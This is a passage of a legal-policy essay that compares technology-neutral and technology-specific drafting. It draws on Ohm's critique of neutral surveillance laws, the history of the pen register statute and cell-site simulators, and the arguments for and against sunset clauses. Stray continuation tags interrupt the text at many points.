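Greenberg's remedy would move the choice of analogy from courts to an agency, not back to Congress. The agency would decide which technologies are equivalent to those on the list, which ones need a compulsory licence, and how much the licence costs. This would delegate more than the present act does, but the delegation would be easier to see because Congress would assign the task explicitly and the agency would have to set a price.

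It is unclear whether the agency would make better decisions. Linford writes in the abstract that administrators would struggle with the same problems as judges and may be no better suited to the job. Lobbying can also distort an agency's decisions, as it distorts legislation. But Linford accepts Greenberg's point that an agency at its slowest may still be quicker than Congress at its fastest. Agencies also already do some of this work, such as helping to run compulsory licences and making exceptions to the ban on breaking digital locks.

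Linford would leave the statute alone and have courts change the remedy when a new technology infringes copyright. Courts often respond to infringement with an injunction, an order to stop, which can end a business. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), a patent case, the Supreme Court held that an injunction should not follow automatically. A year later, in a case against Toyota, an appeals court allowed a judge to set a royalty for future use of a patented invention if the parties could not agree on one. Linford found no copyright case that did the same, and some scholars doubt that courts have the authority to do so. But in 2001 the Supreme Court suggested that continuing payments might suit freelance authors whose articles had gone into a database without their permission.

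Letting judges set a price would mean that a mistaken analogy did less harm. If the judges in Aereo had chosen the wrong analogy, the company would have paid too much or too little, but it could have kept operating while Congress considered the question. However, judges would have more power over policy, because they would set the price as well as choose the analogy.

Neither proposal will satisfy people who object to delegating policy choices at all. Birnhack notes that people who want lawmaking to stay with the legislature for constitutional reasons tend to prefer specific statutes, which give judges a narrower role. They would need a statute that covers only the technologies it lists, with no extension to equivalents, and would have to accept that new technologies go unregulated until the legislature amends the list. Their case is stronger when the interpreter also gains from a broad reading,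 as the executive branch does in Ohm's example of surveillance law.

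## The argument from surveillance law

The officials who interpret a broad surveillance power are often the ones who want to use it. Paul Ohm, then a law professor at the University of Colorado, argued against neutral drafting on this basis in "The Argument Against Technology-Neutral Surveillance Laws," published in a 2010 symposium issue of the *Texas Law Review*. He thinks Congress should usually tie surveillance laws to particular technologies and should have to give reasons whenever it chooses neutral wording.

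### Ohm's premises

Ohm illustrates the usual arguments for neutral drafting with the debate over the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. The act made it harder for the National Security Agency to monitor a foreigner abroad when the call travelled by cable than when it travelled by satellite. By the mid-2000s most long-distance calls went by fibre-optic cable, and the director of national intelligence, Michael McConnell, urged Congress not to tie security to "a snapshot of outdated technology". Congress removed the distinction for foreign targets, temporarily in 2007 and again in 2008.

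Officials had told Congress that almost all transoceanic calls went by satellite in 1978, and that the move to cable had upset the original balance. Kate Martin and Lisa Graves of the Center for National Security Studies testified that telephone companies had relied on both cable and satellite all along. David Kris, who later ran the Justice Department's national security division, called the official account "exaggerated". If they were right, the Congress of 1978 may have had a reason for treating cable and radio differently. Ohm could not establish which account was true. He suspects Congress didn't try hard to find out because it had already accepted neutrality as a principle.

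Ohm's first premise is that technologies with similar functions often differ in ways that matter to privacy. American border officers may search a traveller's bags without suspicion, and scholars have argued about whether that should include the files on a laptop. A laptop and a paper notebook both hold writing, but a laptop can hold far more, much of it highly personal. Nathan Sales, a former Justice Department official, argued for a single rule, partly by comparing laptops with letters and photo albums and partly by appealing to a "principle of technological neutrality". Ohm replies that the comparison should decide the question by itself. If it shows that laptops are like letters and albums, the same rule should apply to them all, and adding a principle of neutrality counts the same point twice.

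The second premise is that a neutral law avoids gaps by spreading to things the legislature never studied. In 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act, which requires telecommunications carriers to design their networks so that police with a lawful order can tap them. The hearings were mostly about digital telephone switches. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission extended the act to broadband providers and to internet calling services that connect with the telephone network, despite objections from libraries and universities, and an appeals court upheld the decision. Ohm says that a law which grows this way "loses its tether to the evidence Congress considered". The example is weaker than it looks, because Congress had expressly authorized the commission to extend the act, and the commission heard the objectors before deciding.

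Ohm puts most weight on his third premise, about who receives the delegated power. He thinks neutral drafting makes sense when it passes decisions to experts who know more than Congress. But a neutral surveillance law usually passes them to the White House, the Justice Department and the intelligence agencies, which he thinks see only one side of the conflict between security and privacy. He cites the FBI's wiretapping abuses under J. Edgar Hoover, the warrantless monitoring that began after September 11, 2001, and the FBI's misuse of national security letters, which are demands for records that need no judge's approval. A specific law would force the executive to return to Congress when technology changed, because the old power would apply to less and less as people stopped using the technology named in the law.

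### Why he keeps some neutral rules

When a specific law no longer applies, the police could be left free to do anything or barred from acting at all. Ohm thinks neither outcome is likely because two "background rules" apply instead.

One background rule is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bans unreasonable searches and seizures. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), a case about a listening device on a telephone booth, courts have generally asked whether surveillance invades a reasonable expectation of privacy, whatever equipment the police used. The answers are notoriously unclear, which Ohm considers useful here. A government lawyer who can't be sure that a new technique is legal will hesitate to approve it without limits, but can still approve it in an urgent case. The other background rule is the caution of telephone and internet companies, whose help police often need.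 A company that fears a lawsuit from its customers may refuse a request that no statute clearly supports.

Ohm therefore has to explain why neutrality is acceptable in the Constitution but not in statutes. He argues that a bad statute does more damage than a bad judgment. If Congress misjudges a technology, its mistake applies to everyone at once. Congress then turns to other subjects, so it may not notice the harm, and correcting the statute takes another majority. A judge's mistake directly affects only the parties to one case. The next defendant or police force that dislikes the rule has reason to challenge it, and the next judge sees how it works on new facts. But this process requires a later case in which somebody argues the other side, which is normal in a criminal trial but much less common when police ask a judge for permission to begin surveillance.

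Ohm accepts that neutral wording is sometimes right. He wants legislators to find out how technologies work and how people use them before they choose the wording, and to apply the same rule to technologies that are alike in the ways that matter. He does not object to delegation when the recipient has real expertise and no stake in either side of the dispute. His scheme also depends on neutral background rules, because without them Congress could not safely let specific laws lapse.

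Ohm also thinks a law can be too specific. In 2000, newspapers reported that the FBI had a device called Carnivore, which filtered internet traffic. Congress responded in 2001 by requiring police to file a sealed report with a court when they used such a device on a "packet-switched data network", a level of specificity Ohm considers about right. A year later it passed another reporting rule that referred to "DCS 1000", Carnivore's new name. Ohm calls this a mistake and would use a term one or two steps broader than the most specific one, such as "packet-capture device". For software that records what a suspect types, he would write "keystroke logging software", which is broader than the name of the FBI's own program, Magic Lantern, but narrower than "spyware".

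### From dialled numbers to web addresses

Ohm's main example is the pen register. The name comes from old equipment in which the clicks of a rotary telephone moved a pen across paper, and police read the numbers the caller had dialled (Swire 2001, *Administration Wiretap Proposal Hits the Right Issues But Goes Too Far*). A "trap and trace" device instead identifies the source of incoming calls.

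In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), police without a warrant asked a telephone company to use a pen register to record the numbers dialled from the home of a man suspected of robbing a woman and then making threatening calls to her. The Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect those numbers. It contrasted the pen register with the listening device in *Katz*, which had picked up what the caller said. The Court noted that pen registers "do not hear sound" and that police could not even use one to tell whether anybody had answered.

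In the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, Congress defined a pen register as a device that identifies "the numbers dialed or otherwise transmitted on the telephone line" to which it is attached. Police need a court order to use one, but once a government lawyer certifies that the information is likely to be relevant to a criminal investigation, the judge must issue the order without examining the facts behind the certificate. To listen to the call itself, police must meet the much stricter conditions of the Wiretap Act of 1968, including showing probable cause.

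The weak standard was easier to defend when pen registers revealed so little. Section 216 of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed in October 2001, kept the standard but redefined a pen register as any "device or process" that records "dialing, routing, addressing, or signaling information" on the internet or the telephone network, as long as it does not collect the contents of a communication.

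It is hard to say what that covers because the internet has no exact equivalent of a telephone number. If someone rings a public library, a pen register records the library's number but not what the caller asked. If they visit the library's website, the full address of a page may show that they were reading about bankruptcy or a particular disease. If they use a search box, the address may include the words they typed. Swire points out that internet addresses can also reveal less than a telephone number. When a suspect used a web-based email service such as Hotmail, the address might show only that they had visited Hotmail. To find the recipient, police had to look further into the data, at a part that lawyers had traditionally treated as content.

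Police may not collect contents, but section 216 does not define the line between addressing and content, so it is unclear how much of a web address they may record. James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology had proposed limiting the definition to information "that identifies the destination" of a communication and explicitly excluding search terms and the addresses of particular pages. According to Swire, the Justice Department appeared to have rejected this proposal.

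Dempsey's proposal weakens Ohm's use of the example. It named no device or network, so it was as neutral as the text Congress passed, but it would have limited police to information closer to what they had been able to learn from a telephone. Much of the problem with section 216 therefore came from its breadth and its weak standard, and Congress could have avoided both without limiting the law to telephones again.

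Swire had been the Clinton administration's chief counsellor for privacy, and in 2000 he chaired a group from 15 agencies that drafted an update of the 1986 act. He agreed that the telephone wording had to be replaced. "Device" might not cover software, and "telephone line" might not cover wireless messages. But the 2000 proposal would also have required judges to decide for themselves whether the facts justified an order, and the new bill left out that requirement. Writing three weeks after the attacks, while Congress was still considering the bill, Swire recommended hearings and careful study. If Congress insisted on acting at once, he wanted the changes to expire after two years so that it could review them with some experience.

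Congress set much of the PATRIOT Act's surveillance title to expire on December 31, 2005. Section 224, which set that date, listed section 216 among the exceptions, so the new definition in section 216 was permanent from the start.

### What the telephone wording failed to stop

Kevin Bankston's *Only the DOJ Knows* showed in 2007 that the Justice Department was already collecting internet data under the telephone statute when it asked Congress for new authority. This complicates Ohm's account, which suggests that the old definition worked because "numbers dialed" did not cover the internet and the executive had to go to Congress. Bankston was a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group that opposed the government in several of these cases, and he describes himself as a "privacy partisan", but much of his evidence comes from court rulings and the government's own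 filings.

The practice became public in April 2000, when the lawyer Robert Corn-Revere testified to a House subcommittee. Federal marshals had served his client, later identified as the internet provider Earthlink, with a pen register order for the addressing information on a customer's email. Earthlink challenged the order because the government wanted to install Carnivore, which could capture all the traffic on the network. Judge James McMahon accepted that the drafters of the statute had not had email in mind, but he approved the surveillance because he saw "no significant difference" between collecting email addresses and collecting telephone numbers.

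Critics associate this kind of reasoning by analogy with neutral laws, but here a judge applied it to a statute about telephone lines. Bankston found no other written opinion from before 2001 that justified an internet pen register. Orin Kerr, a law professor and former Justice Department lawyer, estimated that judges had signed hundreds of such orders, and possibly thousands. Bankston knew of one refusal, by Judge Patricia Trumbull in November 2000. The Justice Department neither appealed nor publicised her decision. Meanwhile, a presidential working group complained that the statute "is not technology-neutral and has become outdated". When Congress changed the definition, the department called it a clarification.

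The specific wording gave Earthlink grounds to object and Trumbull a reason to refuse. It also led the department to ask Congress to change the definition, which Congress declined to do in 2000. But the wording could have little effect in proceedings where only the government appears, because the person under surveillance doesn't know about the application and nobody else is there to point out that an email account is not a telephone line. Ohm's claim that later cases correct a judge's mistakes also fails in these proceedings, because most of the decisions had no written reasons for later judges to learn from.

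Telephone surveillance had the same problem, even though the statute plainly applied to it. People press keys after a call connects, to enter a bank code or renew a prescription. These digits are dialled on a telephone line, but they are also the content of a message. In 1994 Congress told agencies to use reasonably available technology to record only the digits that route a call. The FBI told Senator Patrick Leahy in 2000 that its devices still worked as they had for decades. In 2001 Congress added an explicit ban on collecting content. Five years later Judge Stephen Smith, a magistrate in Texas, found that the government was using no filter. It was asking to record every digit and promising not to use the content. He refused the application. According to Bankston, the department did not appeal or change its practice, and took similar applications to other magistrates.

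Congress had already legislated on the point twice, in specific terms, so Bankston's remedies have little to do with how a statute describes technology. He wants judges to invite opposing lawyers when an application is new or troubling, and to publish their decisions. He also wants Congress to require notice to people who have been under surveillance, and to let courts exclude evidence that police gathered illegally.

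### Cell-site simulators

A mobile phone regularly identifies itself to the nearest tower so that the network can route calls to it. A cell-site simulator, often called a StingRay after the best-known brand, poses as a tower. Nearby phones respond with their serial numbers, and the operator can locate them from their signals. Pell and Soghoian (2013), in *A Lot More Than a Pen Register, and Less Than a Wiretap*, describe how police use the device to follow a suspect who keeps changing phones. Officers switch it on near the suspect in several places and look for the phone that is present each time. The device also collects data from everyone else's phones in the area, including those of people at home, and leaves no record with the telephone company.

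The pen register statute treated these devices differently before and after 2001. In 1995 a California magistrate, Judge Edwards, considered an application for an earlier device that only listened for signals passing between phones and towers. He held that the statute did not apply because police would not attach anything to a telephone line. Relying on *Smith v. Maryland*, he also found no Fourth Amendment issue. He worried about innocent people's phones and the lack of reports to Congress, but his ruling meant that police did not need an order. The Justice Department took the same view in 1997 guidance, though it still advised prosecutors to apply for an order in some cases.

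After section 216 replaced the definition, the department changed its position. By 2005 it was advising prosecutors that they needed a pen register order, because the new wording seemed to cover all the non-content signals that pass between a phone and a tower. Judge Brian Owsley in Texas disagreed in 2012. He turned down an application because he read the statute as requiring a telephone number or similar identifier, which was what the police were trying to find. The prosecutor and the agent had trouble explaining the equipment to him. He later said that he might have approved simulators before without realising it, since the applications looked like ordinary pen register requests.

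Pell and Soghoian found no sign that Congress had ever formally examined how the devices affected privacy. The department's reading of section 216 thus gave it a statutory basis for a method that Congress had not discussed, which is what Ohm warned about. But the earlier, specific wording had protected people even less. When the law referred to a device attached to a telephone line, the department believed that police could use this equipment without a court order, whereas the neutral wording required at least a weak one.

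Both of Ohm's background rules also failed here. The Fourth Amendment did little to deter the department, because *Smith* seemed to allow the practice. The telephone companies could not object, because police no longer needed them. Ohm considered mobile phones similar enough to landlines that Congress did not need a new debate when people switched. That is reasonable for a list of numbers dialled, but a mobile phone also reveals its owner's location, and can do so when nobody is making a call.

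The background rules later became stricter. In 2015 the Justice Department began requiring a search warrant for simulators in most cases. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to extend *Smith* to a phone company's records of where a customer's phone had been, and held that police generally need a warrant to obtain them. People had to rely on uncertainty for protection for a long time, since *Carpenter* came 23 years after Judge Edwards's ruling.

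Pell and Soghoian propose that an independent body, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, report regularly to Congress on the surveillance tools that police use and the laws they rely on. Ohm's scheme needs something like this, because a specific statute can make the executive go back to Congress only if someone outside the executive knows about the new tool.

### When specific wording removes protection

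Whether a narrow law protects people depends on what police may do without it. Gaps in the law limit police power if police may do only what a statute authorises, but leave them freer if they may do whatever a statute doesn't forbid. The pen register statute bans using the device without an order and authorises using it with one, so it neither forbids nor approves a new tool that falls outside its definition.

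The Wiretap Act's treatment of silent video is an older example. The 1968 act protected conversations, whether on a wire or in a room, and a camera without a microphone does not intercept one. In *United States v. Torres* (1984), the FBI had hidden cameras in Chicago apartments where it believed members of a Puerto Rican armed group were making bombs. The federal appeals court held that the act neither authorised nor prohibited the filming. Under the act alone, police would have needed a demanding order to listen to people in a room but not to watch them.

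The court turned to the Fourth Amendment and borrowed several of the Wiretap Act's conditions, including that a judge find that ordinary methods have failed or are unlikely to work, and that the filming last no longer than necessary. Other appeals courts followed. This is the best evidence for Ohm's view that a neutral constitutional rule can make up for a narrow statute. But the Fourth Amendment restrains only the government. If a landlord hides a microphone in a tenant's bedroom and records the tenant's conversations, the Wiretap Act applies, but if he hides a silent camera, the tenant has to rely on other law, perhaps a state law on voyeurism.

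Distinctions between technologies have also left email with less protection than telephone calls, even when the words are the same. Swire noted in 2001 that a senior Justice Department official had to approve a wiretap on calls but not on email, and that police could intercept calls only when investigating listed serious crimes. The Wiretap Act let courts exclude illegally recorded calls from evidence, but not illegally intercepted email.

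Cooper, a former prosecutor in the Justice Department's computer crime section, wants to remove several of these differences. He proposes four changes to the 1986 act:

- Police would have to meet the same standard for live pen register data as they already do for comparable stored records.
- The Wiretap Act's list of serious crimes and its rule excluding illegal evidence would cover electronic communications as well as speech.
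- Courts could exclude the contents of stored messages that the government obtained illegally.
- Companies that hold communications would have an explicit right to challenge orders for stored data.

The first change would require more than a certificate of relevance. For stored records, the government has to offer specific facts that give reasonable grounds to believe the information is relevant and material to an investigation. Section 216 extended a weak rule for telephone numbers to the internet, while Cooper would mostly extend stronger rules to data that now has weaker protection. Both approaches make the law more neutral, but they have opposite effects on privacy. Ohm's examples from after 2001 extend weak rules, as section 216 did, partly because the executive was asking for the neutral laws.

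Cooper's proposals don't answer all of Ohm's concerns. Police would still usually be the first to decide whether a new device collects content or addressing data, though a stronger standard would make that decision matter less. The right to challenge orders would also help the companies whose caution Ohm relies on, but it would do nothing about simulators, which bypass those companies.

### Whether the argument depends on the state

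Two of Ohm's premises apply to any regulated party. A laptop differs from a notebook whether a border officer or an employer wants to search it. A law that regulates companies can also come to cover more than the evidence behind it supports, as the 1994 act on tappable networks did.

Ohm's premise about delegation is different, because it relies on the executive having an interest in the answer. The judges in *Aereo* gained nothing from choosing cable as the analogy, and each side had lawyers to argue for the comparison it preferred. When the Justice Department decides that a cell-site simulator is a pen register, it enlarges its own powers, often in a secret application that no one opposes. Ohm's remedy also depends on the state being the party regulated. If a privacy statute that regulates companies lapses because its technology has disappeared, the main background rule, the Fourth Amendment,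 won't limit what those companies collect, because it doesn't bind them. His later proposals for commercial privacy law fit this difference, because they keep a broad statute as a floor under the narrow ones.

The full argument for specific drafting applies only to laws that empower the state, and even there it depends on courts or companies being able to object. Part of it also applies to private firms. A company that must take "reasonable" care of its customers' data is the first to decide what that means, has money at stake, and may never have to explain its decision. A specific rule would leave it less room to decide in its own favour, though a regulator with the power to inspect its records could achieve some of the same result under a technology-neutral rule.

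## The case for specific rules that are meant to expire

A technology-specific law usually covers less as technology changes. Ohm sees this narrowing, which most people consider a defect, as an advantage for surveillance powers, because officials who want to keep a fading power must ask the legislature for a new one. A legislature can also force this review by writing an end date into the law. The argument for both is that legislators know little about a new technology when they first regulate it and will know more later.

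### Laws that fade with their technology

A technology-specific law fades when people move to a technology it does not name, which gives it a de facto sunset. Ohm, in the same Texas Law Review article, calls this a technological sunset. He prefers it to a fixed expiry date because nobody can know in advance how long a law will suit the facts, which he calls a "calibration problem". If the term is too short, legislators waste time re-enacting a law that nobody has reason to question, and if it is too long, the law outlasts the conditions it was written for.

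Ohm's example is again the pen register statute of 1986. Its phrase "numbers dialed" still applied when people moved from landlines to cordless phones and then to mobiles, so Congress did not have to vote again until people moved to the internet, which the phrase did not fit. Ohm compares this with two hypothetical fixed terms. A four-year term would have run out in 1990, when there was little new to discuss. A ten-year term would have run out in 1996, too early to judge the internet, and again in 2006, too late. Congress actually changed the wording in 2001, which Ohm considers close to the best possible time. The share of American households using the internet at home had risen from 18% in 1997 to 41.5% in 2000.

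This is too generous. Bankston showed that the Justice Department was collecting internet data under the old wording well before 2001, and Congress had refused to change the definition until the September 11 attacks. The attacks decided the timing more than the spread of the internet did. Ohm also considers only the first renewal of the four-year term. If Congress had kept renewing the law every four years, it would have had a scheduled debate in 1998, when the internet was spreading quickly and there was no emergency.

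A de facto sunset can also fail to end a law that has lost its purpose. The old regulations requiring elevator operators did not fade when operators became unnecessary, because people still use elevators. Even when a technology disappears, the text stays in the statute book, and a judge can apply it to something new by analogy, as Judge McMahon did in applying the telephone statute to email.

Laws that protect people can lose their effect without anyone noticing. If Congress had limited the Video Privacy Protection Act to "prerecorded video cassette tapes" and left out the phrase about similar material, customers would have gradually lost their protection as they stopped renting tapes. Newspapers would have had no expiry date to report, and no legislator would have had to vote for the change.

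A law that names a technology may also come to cover more as people move to that technology. If officials were right that communications moved from satellites to cable, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act expanded in this way without a vote, which is what Ohm fears from neutral laws.

In the pen register example, officials lost power because the public changed technology. When a law regulates companies, the companies themselves often choose the technology. A seller who redesigns a leaf blower to escape a ban deliberately causes a de facto sunset, perhaps within months. Ohm's argument is therefore much weaker for commercial regulation, where a company at least cannot bring forward an end date written into the law by redesigning its product.

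### Laws that end on a date

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Gersen (2007) points out in *Temporary Legislation* that such a law differs formally from a permanent one only in what happens if the legislature does nothing. That difference matters a great deal because passing any law takes so much effort. Time limits of this kind date back at least to the US Constitution, which limits army appropriations to two years. Alexander Hamilton defended the limit because it would make legislators vote publicly on keeping an army at least every two years.

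A duty to review a law, unlike an expiry date, only requires somebody to examine the law and perhaps report to the legislature. The law continues whatever the review concludes. Some statutes on frontier AI contain such duties.

| Device | When it operates | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| De facto sunset | When people leave the named technology | The text stays in force but applies to less and less |
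| Sunset clause | On a date set in the law | The law ends |
| Duty to review | On a date set in the law | The law continues unchanged |

A legislature can combine an end date with a review. The Westminster Foundation for Democracy's *Sunset clauses and post-legislative scrutiny*, which deals with emergency laws such as those passed during the Covid-19 pandemic, treats reviews as central to whether sunset clauses work. Without a review, legislators may know no more at the renewal vote than they did when they first passed the law.

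Gersen's main argument is that legislators who vote again after four years have all the information they had at first, plus whatever they have learned since. If they use it, their second decision should be at least as good as the first. The gain is large when the first decision was probably wrong. If it was probably right, a second vote adds little, takes time, and gives opponents an easy chance to end a good law. The argument also depends on there being a better answer to find. More information helps legislators who disagree about whether a device is dangerous, but it helps less when they agree on the facts and want different things.

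Gersen thinks temporary laws are especially useful for new risks. People tend to overestimate dangers that are vivid or recent, which puts legislators under pressure to act at once. Waiting for calm would be a mistake if the danger is real. A temporary law lets legislators act now and reconsider once people are less frightened. Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, replies that people also underreact to risks they already live with, citing the decades it took to regulate lead, asbestos and cigarettes. Where the public underreacts, the first law is likely to be too weak, and an end date may leave people without even that weak protection.

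Lobbyists often know more than legislators and have reasons to hide what they know. Gersen argues that lobbyists will be more honest if they have to return to get a law renewed, because legislators can then punish them for earlier false claims. He compares this with venture capital, where investors release money in stages and can abandon a company that disappoints them. Kysar doubts that repeated meetings give legislators better information, because the meetings may instead lead legislators to serve the lobbyists regardless of the evidence.

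Legal scholar Sofia Ranchordás applies similar reasoning to innovation. *The Innovation State* (2015) proposes that regulators who are unsure which rules are best should adjust the timing of their rules with sunset clauses, "sunrise" clauses, which delay a rule's start, and experimental regulations. *Experimental lawmaking in the EU* (Ranchordás, 2021) describes one kind of experiment, the regulatory sandbox, as a regime that temporarily waives or modifies requirements for a limited number of businesses. A regulator can see how a new product performs under the looser rules before deciding whether to change the rules for everyone.

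Such experiments can mislead, because people behave differently when they know a rule will end. Kysar gives the example of a temporary tax cut, which may look more effective than a lasting one because taxpayers rush to use it before it expires. A temporary environmental rule may look less effective than a lasting one, because a company that expects it to lapse will put off expensive changes.

### What an end date does to good and bad rules

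A simple calculation shows what a legislature gains and risks by adding an end date to a rule. The numbers are invented, and the chances stay the same from year to year.

| Rule | Assumption | Average life |
|---|---|---|
| Bad rule, permanent | 5% chance of repeal each year | 1 ÷ 0.05 = 20 years |
| Bad rule, four-year terms | 50% chance of renewal each time, no earlier repeal | 4 ÷ 0.5 = 8 years |
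| Good rule, four-year terms | 10% chance of lapsing by accident at each renewal | 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40 years |

The average number of terms a rule lasts is one divided by its chance of ending at each renewal. A bad rule with a 50% chance of ending lasts two terms on average, and a good rule with a 10% chance lasts ten.

The end date removes the bad rule 12 years sooner, but it also puts the good rule at risk. The good rule's average life of 40 years makes that risk look smaller than it is. Its chance of surviving five renewals is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so roughly four in ten good rules would have lapsed by the end of their twentieth year. The damage depends on how quickly the legislature re-enacts the rule. If it always does so after two years, the rule is missing for an average of 2 years in every 42, or about 5% of the time.

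The result for the bad rule depends heavily on the renewal rate. If legislators renew bad rules 80% of the time, the average life is 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20 years, the same as for the permanent rule. At 90% it is 40 years, so the end date makes the bad rule last longer. This happens because the calculation assumes that nobody repeals a temporary rule early. Gersen gives a reason to expect early repeal to be rare. Opponents can block a renewal with less effort than a repeal takes, so they may as well wait. But early repeal does happen. For example, Congress repealed the US Bankruptcy Act of 1800 three years into its five-year term.

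Shorter terms do not solve the problem. With two-year terms and the same chances at each renewal, the bad rule lasts 4 years on average, but the good rule lasts only 20 years. An end date is useful to the extent that legislators can tell good rules from bad ones when they vote on renewal.

The sums leave out several costs:

- **Compliance:** companies may have to change their systems when a rule starts, again when it lapses, and a third time if it returns.
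- **Uncertainty:** people cannot plan with confidence as a renewal approaches, even if the legislature does renew the rule.
- **Harm during a gap:** a rule that is missing for 5% of the time may be missing when a disaster happens, and the harm could then exceed all the benefit of the other years.

They also leave out a benefit, because legislators can use a renewal to improve a rule that is partly good and partly bad.

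Kysar objects that a legislature can repeal a lasting law whenever it learns that the law was wrong. Her example is the US ban on travel by foreigners with HIV, which Congress wrote into statute in 1993 and removed in 2008, when scientists agreed that such travel posed no health risk. Repeal was possible, but it took 15 years. Under a four-year term, Congress would have had to vote in 1997 to keep the ban, though we can't know whether it would have let the ban lapse.

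### Lobbying and routine renewal

Kysar thinks lasting laws should be the norm, partly because temporary ones encourage lobbying. An interest group that benefits from a law has to win it again at every renewal, and legislators can collect campaign contributions and other favours each time.

In theory, an interest group should pay less for a law that lasts a shorter time. In Gersen's calculation, a law is worth v a year and each year's benefit counts for a fraction δ of the year before, so a permanent law is worth v ÷ (1 − δ). If v is $1 million and δ is 0.9, a permanent law is worth $10 million and a four-year law is worth about $3.4 million (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729). But the group pays again for the next term. Kysar adds that American campaign finance law limits how much a legislator can receive at one time, so legislators may prefer several smaller payments to a single large one.

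She quotes a member of Congress who, when asked why temporary tax breaks were not made permanent, answered, "Why, I'd lose all my friends!" When President Obama proposed making the research tax credit permanent after nearly three decades of renewals, Republican senators asked for an extension instead.

One reply is that legislators can also threaten to repeal permanent laws. Kysar attributes this argument to George Yin, whose article *Temporary-Effect Legislation, Political Accountability, and Fiscal Restraint* (2009) defends temporary tax laws. She answers that the threat of repeal is weaker, because repeal requires both houses and the president's signature, while a temporary law lapses if Congress does nothing. She is right, but most of her evidence comes from tax breaks, and Viswanathan (2007), in *Sunset Provisions in the Tax Code*, argues that many of these were really permanent laws,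 with end dates added to get around budget rules. Kysar makes a similar distinction. Her presumption against temporary laws is strongest for tax cuts, and she would relax it for emergencies and experiments. A rule on a new technology that legislators actually intend to reconsider could fall within that exception.

Companies that want to keep an expiring tax break have to lobby for its renewal, but companies that dislike an expiring safety rule only have to delay the vote until the rule lapses. An end date therefore helps whichever side benefits if legislators do nothing, which for most business regulation is the regulated industry.

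The opposite worry is that legislators will renew every law without reviewing it. Gersen accepts that new information is useless if legislators ignore it, and he found examples of both careless renewal and serious debate. The Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, a study of American states, concludes that such laws work best when the threat of expiry is credible and renewal is an active choice. A legislature could encourage this by requiring a published review before the vote and keeping each renewal out of large bills that members feel they have to pass. But a more demanding procedure also makes a good rule more likely to lapse by accident.

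Renewing expiring laws also takes up legislators' limited time. Kysar cites a study in which expiring laws significantly constrained the agendas of 56% of congressional committee chairs. This is a particular problem for technology-specific drafting, which replaces one broad law with several narrow ones. Ten narrow laws with four-year terms would need an average of five renewals every two years.

### Investment under a rule that may end

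A company has less reason to spend money complying with a rule that may soon disappear. Suppose a hypothetical safety system costs $10 million and saves a company $2 million a year in penalties while the rule lasts. Under a four-year rule, the system would save only $8 million, so the company may prefer to pay the penalties and hope the rule lapses. Under an eight-year rule, the system would save $16 million and be worth buying.

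Temporary benefits can discourage investment in the same way. Kysar cites a claim that businesses invested too little in alternative energy because the tax subsidies for it were temporary. Uncertainty can persist even when renewal is routine. In 2007 General Electric warned investors that a valuable tax provision was about to expire, although Congress had extended it all four times before. Some laws would hardly work with an end date. For example, few people would plan their retirement around a public pension that might stop in ten years.

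Defenders of temporary laws can reply that permanent laws also change, often without warning. *Sunset clauses and experimental regulations* (2015), another article by Ranchordás, argues that some temporary uncertainty may be necessary for laws to keep up with society and so provide enough certainty in the long run. Kysar herself accepts that a fixed date can help people prepare for a change, provided the legislature really intends to reconsider the law then. A de facto sunset has no such date, so a company may not learn that its new product falls outside the old law until a court decides the question.

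A longer term would protect investment but also keep a bad rule in force longer. The right length depends partly on what compliance requires. A reporting rule can have a short term because companies lose little if it lapses, but a rule that requires them to rebuild a factory needs a much longer one.

### What happens when a rule lapses

When a law expires, people can end up freer or at risk, depending on what the law did. When a surveillance power expires, officials can no longer use it. Those who still need it know it has gone and are well placed to ask for it back. When a safety rule expires, companies may do what it used to forbid. The people it protected have to ask for its return, and they may be scattered, poorly organised, or unaware that it ever existed.

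Political opponents often disagree about whether a law's expiry restores a freedom or creates a danger. In 1994 Congress banned certain assault weapons for ten years. When the ban lapsed, gun owners who had opposed it regained a freedom, and its supporters lost what they saw as a protection.

*The Innovation State* favours experiments when regulators are unsure which rules are best, but not when they are unsure whether something threatens public health or safety. This limit is sensible, but it excludes many of the technologies people most want to regulate. It can also be hard to apply at first, when nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous.

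A legislature can sometimes choose whether its future inaction will remove a protection or restore it. A temporary safety rule ends unless the legislature renews it. The alternative is a permanent safety rule with a temporary exemption for new products, which become subject to the rule when the exemption expires. Regulatory sandboxes use this kind of exemption. The drawback is that innovators may lose permission to sell a harmless product because the legislature was busy with something else.

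When a temporary amendment expires, it may also revive an older law that legislators no longer want. Kysar discusses the US estate tax, which Congress had repealed for 2010 only. Without further legislation, the tax would have returned with a $1 million exemption, even if most members preferred $3.5 million. The same could happen with a technology-specific law. If Congress had given its 2001 definition of a pen register an end date, expiry would have brought back the 1986 wording about telephone lines and the doubts about whether it covered the internet.

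Legislators can reduce this risk by stating what will apply after the end date. Ohm's later privacy proposal does this for companies by placing narrow laws above a broad permanent one, so the general duties remain if a narrow law lapses. Legislators can also tie a change in the law to an event instead of a date, an approach related to the automatic adjustments that Kysar (2019) discusses in *Dynamic Legislation*. For example, a law on fax machines could end once fewer than 1% of businesses use them. The law would then follow the technology, as Ohm wants, and its text would also be removed from the statute book. But the legislature would have to decide whom to trust to measure fax use and declare that the condition had been met.

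## Whether legislatures return to laws that time has overtaken

The case for technology-specific drafting assumes that legislators will vote again when a law no longer fits. Some laws leave the timing to them, some expire on a set date, and a few provide for regular review. Five laws, four of them on surveillance, give an idea of how soon legislators return to a law and how much of it they reconsider.

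### The Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which has no deadline

The US Electronic Communications Privacy Act, whose section on pen registers Congress rewrote in 2001, turned 40 in October 2026. Congress set no date for updating the act but, according to Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* (2026), expected it to last a decade, or maybe two, before it needed updating.

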